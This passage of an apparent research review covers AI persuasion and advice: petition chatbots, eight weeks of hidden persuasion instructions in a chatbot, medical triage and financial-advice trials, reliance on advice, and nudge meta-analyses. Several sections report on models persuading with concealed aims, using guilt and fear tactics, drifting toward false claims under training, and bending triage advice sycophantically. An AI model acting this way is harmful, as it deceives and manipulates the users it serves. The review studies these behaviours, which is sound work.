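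Information still raised signing by 16.2 points, about four fifths of the average for the other strategies. In the first experiment, facts about the issue did about as well as other approaches (12 points against 13). However, the 16.2-point rise includes any effect of the model urging people to sign, and the model chose facts that favoured one side. The researchers also asked the control group whether they wanted to sign, but no group talked to a model that urged them to sign without giving any arguments, so the experiment cannot show how much the facts added to the urging.

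Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the fifteen combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, these estimates are very imprecise. Rough 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate link is possible. It is safer to conclude that a strategy's effect on attitudes poorly predicts its effect on signatures.

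The kind of fact may matter too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told a model to explain concretely what individual gifts to Save the Children achieve. People who talked to the model gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group. The trial did not compare this approach with others, but it shows that a conversation built around facts can get people to give money. Someone who already cares about children in poverty may learn little from another statistic about poverty, and more from hearing what 50 pence would buy.

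### Persuading and mobilising

Political scientists distinguish between persuading people who disagree and mobilising people who already agree but have not acted. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the petition conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did.

Suppose a man rates his support for a tree-protection petition at 3 out of 7. Good evidence might move him to 4, which is still not enough to make him sign. A woman who starts at 7 can't rate it any higher, but she has never got round to signing anything and might do so if asked at the right moment. Only a count of signatures would record the effect on her, because a study of attitudes would show a change only in him. A campaign that chose its script from the attitude study would therefore pick the one that raised his rating, even though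 it didn't get him to sign.

This analysis was exploratory, but a check suggested that the pattern did not arise only because supporters had no room to move up the scale. The pattern also fits the rest of the results. Facts can give unconvinced people a reason to change their minds, while supporters already have reasons and may need a prompt to act.

Given this distinction, the extra signatures are weak evidence that AI can talk people into causes they oppose, and stronger evidence that it can get people to act on sympathies they already have. That could still matter politically, since petitions and elections often depend on which side's supporters take part.

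### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade.

The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. The instructions limited it to arguing briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used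 an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views towards the side argued, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, percentage points | 1 (not significant) | 21 |
| Typical length of the persuasive text | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

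The hidden instructions seldom took effect. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Without these additions, even more people would have missed it.

The results make it possible to separate how many people a message reaches from how much it moves them:

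average effect = extra share of people reached × effect on each person reached

The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues estimate that those people moved by 0.068 standard deviations, and 0.51 × 0.068 gives roughly the 0.034 in the table. If they had moved as much as people did after the overt conversation, the average would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). Many people never heard the argument, which explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and those who heard it moved less, which explains the remaining factor of about five.

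Much of the fivefold difference is probably because a passing remark in a conversation about household bills is weaker than a sustained argument. Timing may explain some of it too, since the researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately, while people in the hidden group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. This is only suggestive, because those people may differ from the rest in other ways.

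Other evidence shows that such effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders. Among the people AI had persuaded, the average shift in attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months. The AI fundraiser had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Fading matters less for a petition, because the signature remains, but it matters a great deal for anything a person has to keep doing.

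Velez and colleagues measured opinions, so their experiment does not show whether hidden prompts could get people to sign or donate. Their prompts were also deliberately mild, and a company could push harder. But even with these prompts, users were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Low take-up would also shrink the overall effect of the petition conversations. When researchers in California invited patients to try drug-plan software, 4% enrolled. If 4% of the people a charity contacted agreed to a seven-minute conversation, and it raised signing among them by 19.7 points, signing among everyone contacted would rise by only 0.8 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues for this reason that getting people's attention is harder than persuading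 them once they are listening. Attention is less of an obstacle when people raise the subject themselves, as when they ask a chatbot which insurance to buy.

### Informing and persuading

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and openness about its aim, so the person can examine the case and reject it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

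By this definition, none of the petition conversations was purely rational persuasion, because the models concealed their aim. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards, but a campaign might not. Some strategies also gave people more to examine than others. People can check a claim about the number of children in poverty, but telling them "you seem like someone who acts on your values" gives them no reason to think the petition is a good one.

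Manipulative tactics do not always make an AI model more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. On public policy, explicit instructions to use tactics such as guilt and fear raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. On finance and health, the explicit instructions did increase some changes of belief. For petitions, the study measured only whether people said they were willing to sign.

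People are also poor judges of whether they have been informed. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that people rated a model as more informative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than against one. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

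An adviser judged by whether people act therefore has a reason to use methods that do not inform them. A campaign that tested the eight petition strategies and kept those that got the most signatures would first drop the strategy of giving facts about the issue. This would happen even if the campaign did not intend to deceive anyone, because it would be choosing strategies by signatures alone.

Training can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users, and instructed the models to stay truthful. Harmful content, such as false claims or inflammatory rhetoric, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most increases were small. For example, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4% of one model's sales pitches. False claims became less common in the other model's social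 media posts.

### Help with acting on a decision

A method that conveys no facts can still serve the person if it helps them do what they already want to do. Planning was the most effective single strategy in the petition experiment, and it has long been used outside politics. An if-then plan links a situation to an action, such as "If I feel hungry at the office, I will go and buy a salad." According to *The Best Laid Plans*, a study of who benefits from such plans, they help people begin an action they already intend to take, rather than motivating them to take it.

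If-then plans have modest benefits. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) combined 12 comparisons involving 2,399 adults. People who made if-then plans reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than people who received the same encouragement without the plans (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48). All the studies relied on people's own reports of what they ate.

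A person who wants to eat better and keeps forgetting would probably welcome this kind of help, and it would still work if the adviser explained what it was doing. That makes it different from a hidden appeal to guilt. The petition results give the reply some support, because the extra signatures came mainly from people who already backed the cause.

But people can agree with a cause without wanting to sign a petition and receive a charity's emails. Participants could also sign as soon as the conversation ended, so they had little time to forget and little need for a plan. Asking "When will you sign?" may have worked partly by implying that the person had already decided. We can't tell from the number of signatures who was glad of the help and who felt pressured. Asking signers a few weeks later whether they were pleased to have signed would be a better test.

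## Whether people can obtain good AI advice and judge it

To benefit from a knowledgeable adviser, a person has to describe the problem well enough to get good advice, and then recognise that the advice is good. People who received the Medicare letter in the Wisconsin trial were spared most of this work, but a chatbot user has to decide what to tell it and how much to trust the reply.

### Ten medical problems

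Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios each and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based their choice on.

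Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's explanation counted as correct if it named at least one condition on that list.

They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

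| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Somewhat under half |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | About the same as people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The "somewhat under half" in the table follows from this ratio. The differences between the groups on the level of care could easily be due to chance. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical questions.

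The right level of care matters more to a patient than the name of the disease, because a patient can go to the right place without knowing the name. The models did worse on this measure, choosing the right level only 56.3% of the time when they had all the facts. A near miss, such as urgent primary care instead of a hospital emergency department, counted as wrong. Even a user who passed on every detail and followed the model's advice would have chosen the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten.

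### Where the information was lost

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, averaged across the three models, compared with 95% when they had the full text. At most about a third of people's final answers included one. So in at least about half of the conversations where the model had mentioned a relevant condition, the person left it out of their answer.

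The first loss happened partly because people did not know which symptoms mattered. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could say.

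A single missing word could change the advice. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026) describes two people with the headache scenario who both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other did not mention the sudden onset, which a doctor would have asked about, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room.

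The models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with missing symptoms. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their answers, and 39% of these were correct. People would have done almost as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random, so they had little ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

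Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results in each scenario barely predicted real people's results. A company that tests its health chatbot only on exam questions and simulated users could therefore miss both losses.

The experiment is a limited guide to real illness. Unlike sick people, participants could reread a written description of the symptoms, but they also had no pain and little reason to try hard. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions that people could look up easily, so a chatbot might compare better with a search engine on rare ones.

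### Newer models and chatbots that ask questions

The three models in Bean and colleagues' trial are now several generations old. Newer models probably know more medicine, but these three already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so lack of medical knowledge explains little of that gap. It matters more whether newer models are better at getting the facts from people.

Doctors do this by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

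Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested whether a chatbot could do the same. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots, all of which used Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before giving a diagnosis. Two of these used the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own.

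The chatbots that interviewed users were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. A chatbot was correct if the five diagnoses it listed included the one the participant later reported getting from a clinician. Chatbots that asked standard questions were correct in 78% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit seems to come from asking questions rather than from any particular list.

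This suggests that better design can reduce the first loss. The study does not show whether the second has shrunk, because it measured the chatbot's diagnosis and not what the person believed or did afterwards. The accuracy figures also cover only people who had a clinician's diagnosis to report, and Google employees ran the study on a Google product. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for a structured chatbot over a plain one built on the same model. That trial, also by Google, helped 802 American adults prepare for medical appointments but did not measure the effects on the appointments themselves.

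*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a trial, measured people's decisions before and after they used either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks about symptoms step by step. The share of people choosing the right level of care rose from 53% to 65% with Ada and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. Most of Ada's advantage came from cases that needed no professional care. People recognised 13% of these before using Ada and 37% afterwards. With ChatGPT the share fell from 16% to 8%, so the chatbot made people more likely to seek care they did not need.

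Newer models tested on their own have had mixed results in advising people where to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, which recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of clear emergencies and too much care in 65% of cases that people could have managed at home. But results depend partly on the test format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right level of care 64% of the time in an exam-style format, and 70% when they received messages like those a patient might write and could answer freely.

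The user's account can also distort the advice. In the ChatGPT Health study, when the description included friends or family playing down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases were much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care. This resembles sycophancy, although it may be reasonable to give some weight to what a relative has noticed.

None of these studies repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison using a leading model from 2026, so nobody has shown that the gap between models and their users has closed. A trial in China comes closest. Its registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, describes a plan for 6,360 adults to judge a medical case before and after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration contains no results.

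### Financial advice over a simulated lifetime

Medical scenarios have an answer that doctors can agree on, but financial advice is harder to score because its effects build up over decades and depend on luck. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by combining real people's questions with a simulation of their working lives and retirement.

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an LLM and then ask it for advice on spending and on investing, and kept 952 of the responses. They then simulated people who earn wages, lose jobs, pay tax, invest and retire. Each simulated year, they matched each person with a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, replaced the figures in the prompt with the simulated person's own, and sent the edited prompt to GPT-5.2. A second LLM turned the reply into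 numbers for spending, saving and investment, which the simulated person followed exactly.

Following the advice would move most respondents from what they said they were doing towards what standard economic theory recommends. Almost every simulated person had savings above $10,000 by age 30, while many respondents of all ages had very little. Nearly all the simulated people held shares, mainly through diversified funds rather than individual companies or cryptocurrency, and the proportion of their money in shares fell after age 45. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a later model.

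The advice was weaker on the details. GPT-5.2 relied on rules of thumb and round numbers. It told people who had just lost a job to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid this, and it advised retired people to spend too little. Some of these problems shrank when the researchers wrote their own prompts, with full financial details and an explicit request for lifetime planning, so the model could give better advice than it gave in response to most people's questions.

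The advice also differed between groups. Simulated wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher when the prompts came from men, from people who scored well on financial knowledge, or from people who had used AI for financial guidance before. The AI advised women and people with less financial knowledge to hold less in shares, and it advised people new to AI to save less.

To find out why men and women received different advice, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added a label such as "I am a man". When prompts by men and women carried the same label, about two thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds remained, so that part came from what they had written. The other third came from the model answering the same prompt differently depending on the label.

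A developer could in principle remove the part that comes from the label, but the part that comes from the prompts is harder to deal with because some of it may reflect real differences in what people want. A woman who writes that she is worried about losing money should perhaps get more cautious advice. But if she is worried only because nobody has explained how long-term investing works, a good adviser would discuss it with her before recommending a smaller holding.

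The simulation assumes that people follow the advice completely, every year, for life, so it shows what they would gain from following the advice, not from merely having access to it. People who follow only part of the advice could get quite different results. For example, someone who buys shares on a chatbot's advice and sells them after the first fall in the market may end up with less than if they had kept the money in a savings account.

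The survey also made the first task easier than it is in ordinary use. The researchers asked people to describe their finances before asking for advice, told them to assume that the model had no information about them, and then made sure that the figures matched the simulated person. Someone who types "should I invest my bonus?" would give the model much less information.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

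Over-reliance means accepting advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A person can do both. Of the 29 participants in the Ada app trial who started with the right answer and received wrong advice, eight abandoned their answer. Of the 170 who started with a wrong answer and received right advice, only 63 switched to the right one. Under-reliance therefore left 107 participants with a wrong answer, compared with eight for over-reliance. If everyone in these two groups had followed the app's advice, 170 people would have corrected a mistake and 29 would have made one.

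Suppose a woman has 100 decisions to make and an adviser who is right about 80 of them. On her own she is right 60% of the time, whether or not the adviser is right. For each decision she either takes the advice or ignores it and uses her own judgement. If she accepts a share a of the right advice and a share w of the wrong advice, her number of correct decisions is

80 × (a + 0.6(1 − a)) + 20 × 0.6(1 − w)

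| How she uses the advice | Right advice accepted, of 80 | Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Accepts 70%, without telling good from bad | 56 | 14 | 74 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Accepts only right advice | 80 | 0 | 92 |

If a person can't tell good advice from bad, she should accept all of it, because the adviser is right more often than she is. Checking the advice helps only if she can spot its mistakes better than chance. Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were only slightly better than chance at this.

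Some mistakes also matter more than others. Accepting 90% of advice instead of 70% would gain her 6.4 correct decisions and lose her 2.4 that she would have got right on her own, raising her total by four, to 78. But she would be worse off if each lost decision did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as each gained one did good. That could easily happen if the adviser sometimes tells people with dangerous headaches to lie down.

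Professionals can have the same problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases.

### Whether an explanation helps people judge

An explanation could help the woman in the example in two ways. It might make all the advice more convincing, so that she accepts 90% of it, right or wrong, and makes 78 correct decisions. Or it might expose some of the mistakes, so that she accepts 90% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice, and makes 84 correct decisions. Both explanations would lead her to accept more good advice and improve her results, so a trial needs to include some wrong advice to distinguish them.

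An explanation helps people catch a mistake only if they can check it. If software recommends a drug plan on the grounds that it covers a particular medicine, a customer can look up whether it does. If a chatbot says that a user's headache is probably due to stress because they have been working long hours, the explanation sounds reasonable whether or not it is true. Most users would not notice, as a doctor would, that the chatbot never asked how the headache began.

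The available evidence suggests that people without expert knowledge often judge advice by how it sounds. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults advice about eight financial decisions. They wrote three versions of each piece of advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, with the same facts, main reasoning and recommendation. They also varied whether the source label was correct, missing or wrong.

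The style affected people's opinion of the advice more consistently than the label did. People preferred the planner's style even when they weren't told that a planner had written it. An AI model can easily imitate that style, so a professional tone is weak evidence that a professional has checked the advice. Kapadia and colleagues asked people only whether they would feel comfortable following the advice, and had checked all of it for accuracy, so the study could not test whether people would have noticed an error.

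*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a much smaller study, asked five doctors and ten people without medical training to rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The others rated all three models favourably and about equally. This is weak evidence on its own, because only ten people without medical training took part and most of them were young Europeans. But it fits the persuasion experiments, where listeners were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

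None of these studies compared the same advice with and without an explanation. They do suggest that an explanation will often give people another reason to trust the adviser, since people who need advice usually know too little to find its flaws. Explanations seem most likely to help when they refer to facts the person already knows or can easily look up, such as their own income or the list of drugs a plan covers.

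### Warnings and experience

Companies often place a notice beside a chatbot warning that it can make mistakes, but the notice doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If it led the woman in the example to accept only half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, she would make 70 correct decisions instead of 74.

TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested a stronger version of such a warning. Participants sorted geometric shapes into categories, or judged whether images were real or made by AI, with advice from an AI system that became less accurate as the experiment went on. The researchers told some participants to question every piece of advice. This hardly changed how they used the advice, and if anything they performed slightly worse.

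People noticed the errors without being told to look for them, and trusted the system less as it deteriorated, which protected them against bad advice. But their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved again, so they then used good advice too little. These were quick visual tasks on which people could form their own opinion, so a warning might work differently for medical or financial questions.

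Outside experiments, people do not seem to follow chatbots blindly, but few check the answers. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. Of these chatbot users, 30 said they had followed its advice and 12 said they had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The survey cannot show how many people relied on the chatbot too little, because someone who neither checked an answer nor acted on it may just have been curious.

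How people use advice also changes as they get used to it, and most trials are too short or too simple to detect this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which an algorithm helped people make decisions, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They divide the effect of regular use into two parts:

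effect of regular use = effect of first use + effect of getting used to it

Suppose a symptom chatbot raises the share of good decisions by 5 percentage points the first time people use it. If they check its answers less carefully after a few months, and this lowers the share by 8 points, it ends up 3 points lower than it would be with no chatbot. A trial that observed only the first conversation would find only the 5-point gain. Regular use could also improve decisions further, if people learn which symptoms to mention and which kinds of answer to doubt. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping access at different times for different people, which would measure both the initial effect and how it changes with regular use. It would also show whether people decide worse without the adviser after they have come to depend on it.

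## What separates the trials that worked from those that did not

The table compares the main trials on the features that might explain their results. Each effect is measured against that trial's own comparison group, which got either nothing or plainer information.

| Trial | What people lacked | Tailored to | At the moment of choice | Named an option | What acting took | Outcome measured | Effect |
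|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-specific appliance labels | Local running cost | State | Yes | No | Picking another model on a screen | Hypothetical choice | Lifetime cost down $10, under 1% |
| Running costs at an online fridge shop | Running cost | Nobody | Yes | No | Clicking on another model | Purchase | Lower-graded fridges, no clear saving |
| Swiss appliance letter | Cost of their own appliances | Household | No | A class of appliance | Buying an appliance | Purchase | Models bought used 14% less electricity |
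| Fuel costs for car buyers | Fuel cost | Driver's mileage | Partly | No | Choosing a different car | Purchase | None detected |
| Home energy reports | Their use compared with neighbours' | Household | No, but repeated | Tips | Many small acts | Meter reading | Electricity use down 2% |
| AI-written tips in Beijing | Which acts would save energy | Student | No, but weekly | Tips | Many small acts | Readings typed in by students | Use fell 18 points more than with written feedback |
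| Wisconsin drug-plan letter | Cost of each plan | Person's drugs | Shortly before the deadline | Yes | A phone call | Switching | +10 points |
| Californian software, costs only | Cost of each plan | Person's drugs | On logging in | No | Switching plan | Switching | +1 point, not significant |
| Californian software with expert score | Cost, and how to weigh it | Person's drugs | On logging in | Yes | Switching plan | Switching | +8 points |
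| Virginia plan recommendation | Which plan suited their risk | Person's risk | Yes | Type of plan | Picking a plan on a screen | Choice with small real stakes | +21 points |
| Californian insurance emails | That they qualified for a better plan | Eligibility | No | Type of plan | Switching plan | Switching | +3 points |
| British renewal notice | Last year's premium | Customer | About a month before renewal | No | Shopping around or a phone call | Switching or negotiating | +3 points for combined home cover, none for motor |
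| Symptom chatbots | What the symptoms meant | What the user typed | Yes | Usually | Picking an answer | Hypothetical choice | No better than usual sources |
| ChatGPT on a charity donation | Possibly nothing | The conversation | Yes | Often a sum | Typing a number | Real donation | None detected |
| AI petition conversations | A reason or a prompt to sign | The conversation | Yes | Yes | Filling in a form | Signature | +13 and +20 points |

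The trials differ in many ways at once, and nobody can say whether a 10-point rise in plan switching is a better result than a 2% fall in electricity use. Randomising a feature within one trial therefore gives much better evidence of its effect than comparing results across trials. Comparisons across trials are more useful for showing where an explanation fails.

### Six explanations

Correcting people's errors should change average choices more when the errors run in one direction than when they cancel out. This fits the Wisconsin letter, where every mistake about cost meant overpaying, because nobody can pay less than the price of the cheapest plan. It also fits the car trials, where buyers' errors showed no consistent bias. But users of the cost-only software in California could overpay in the same way, and the information hardly changed how many of them switched. No trial randomised the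 direction of people's errors, so the evidence comes only from comparing trials.

When researchers randomised tailoring, it slightly improved choices in the label experiment and made people slightly more likely to say they had followed a chatbot's personal advice. But the car trials, which based their figures on each buyer's own mileage, suggest that tailoring alone doesn't explain why some trials worked. Tailoring probably matters most where the best option differs from person to person, as it does with air conditioners and drug plans. The Californian emails could be much the same for everyone because one type of plan suited most of the households that qualified.

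The difference in results between the Virginia experiment and the Californian emails could reflect timing or how much attention people were paying, since the trials differed in both. Two other trials count against timing as the explanation. The Swiss letter changed what households bought even though it reached most of them before they had started shopping, and the online fridge shop showed costs on the product page without producing a clear saving. The closest any single trial came to testing timing was the motor insurer's reminder, sent two weeks after the renewal notice. It had no detectable effect, but it was also a second message, so it did not test timing alone.

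Ease of acting could mean that acting takes few steps or that it requires giving up little. The fridge shop is again an exception under the first meaning, because switching to another model took one click. The second meaning fits the table better, although the cost-only software remains an exception. A car buyer who chooses the efficient model may lose space or power, whereas many people in the Wisconsin trial seem to have had little attachment to their plans. None of these trials varied the effort or the sacrifice while keeping the message the same.

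The evidence for repeating information is strongest for behaviour that people repeat, such as using energy at home. Opower randomised how often households received its reports and when the reports stopped, and households that kept receiving them saved more energy. But in Wisconsin, one letter was enough to lead more people to switch drug plans, which they needed to do only once.

Evidence from within trials also suggests that a recommendation adds something to raw facts. This evidence is clear in Virginia but only suggestive for the Californian software. A recommendation is not always needed, since the British renewal notice increased switching without naming an alternative. The symptom chatbots show that naming options is not enough if people cannot pick out the right one.

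### When information works

Information seems most likely to change a person's decision when they lack a fact that would change which option is best for them, someone else has done the calculation, and acting on the answer means giving up little that they care about.

The evidence for these conditions varies in strength. The first is almost a matter of logic, and the motor insurance customers illustrate it, since most of those surveyed already shopped around. The Wisconsin test of comparison friction, which was randomised, supports the second. The third is a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing trials after their results were known. If it is right, cost information would help people choosing between two identical broadband services more than people choosing a house.

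Even where information worked, as with the Wisconsin letter and the Californian emails, most recipients did not act on it.

### How large a typical effect is

The table contains mostly published trials, and trials that find an effect are more likely to be published. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids this problem by using the complete records of two American "nudge units", government teams that test small changes to letters, emails and forms. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that forbids nothing and leaves financial incentives almost unchanged. The term covers much of the information provision in the table. Many studies also count defaults as nudges, but DellaVigna and Linos left both defaults and financial incentives out of their main comparison.

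| | Trials in academic journals | Nudge unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 26 | 126 |
| Average effect, percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33% | 8% |
| Median size of a treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect the median trial could reliably detect, percentage points | 6.3 | 0.8 |

The last two rows, from the working paper DellaVigna and Linos (2020), help explain the gap. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 6.3-point effect has a standard error of about 2.25 points, so its result is statistically significant only above about 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a significant estimate must be at least three times too large. A journal that publishes mainly significant results from such trials will therefore publish mainly overestimates, even if every researcher is honest.

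In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics write up and publish only about a tenth of trials without a significant result. Adjusting for this lowered the journal average to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. They thought selective publication and small samples could account for the whole gap. In the published version, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Journal trials, for example, used more face-to-face contact, while the government units relied more on letters and emails.

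A single weak study also inflates the average from 6.4 to 8.7 points. In it, telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same appeared to triple the organic share, from 25% to 76%. The blog Data Colada points out that the researchers did not randomly assign shoppers to the control condition.

The Wisconsin result in the table above came from 406 people. If they were split about evenly between groups, the difference in switching had a standard error of about 4 percentage points and needed to exceed about 8 to be statistically significant. The 10-point estimate is close to that threshold, so the true effect could well be smaller. The trials of British renewal notices and Californian emails were far larger, so chance is less likely to have exaggerated their effects of about 3 points.

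Effects may also be smaller in trials that run for longer. Brandon and colleagues cite an estimate from DellaVigna and Linos that the effect is 0.7% smaller for each extra day before the outcome is measured. Compounded over a year, that would remove more than 90% of the effect. But the standard error is 0.4, so the data are also compatible with no decline.

### The dispute over publication bias

Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudging and found that treated and untreated groups differed by an average of 0.43 standard deviations of the outcome (d = 0.43). They found some publication bias but based their main conclusions on the uncorrected average.

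In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data. They combined models of how likely different results are to be published with models of how reported effects grow as studies become less precise. They gave more weight to the models that predicted the data better.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected average, d | Corrected average, d (95% credible interval) |
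|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information about the options | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

The data on interventions that gave information were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. The evidence on changes in structure was inconclusive. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections to the full data and found average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

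Some nudges could work even if the average effect is zero. Maier and colleagues found that effects varied between studies within all three kinds of nudge. *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), a Data Colada post by Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, argues that averaging such different studies tells us nothing, with or without a correction. The largest effect in the data, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and people ate more of it.

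Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the models used to correct for publication bias assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the reported effects are positive, so a model that centres the curve near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. If most nudges instead do a little good and a few do a lot, the published record could look the same with far fewer missing studies, and it is impossible to tell from the data alone which account is right.

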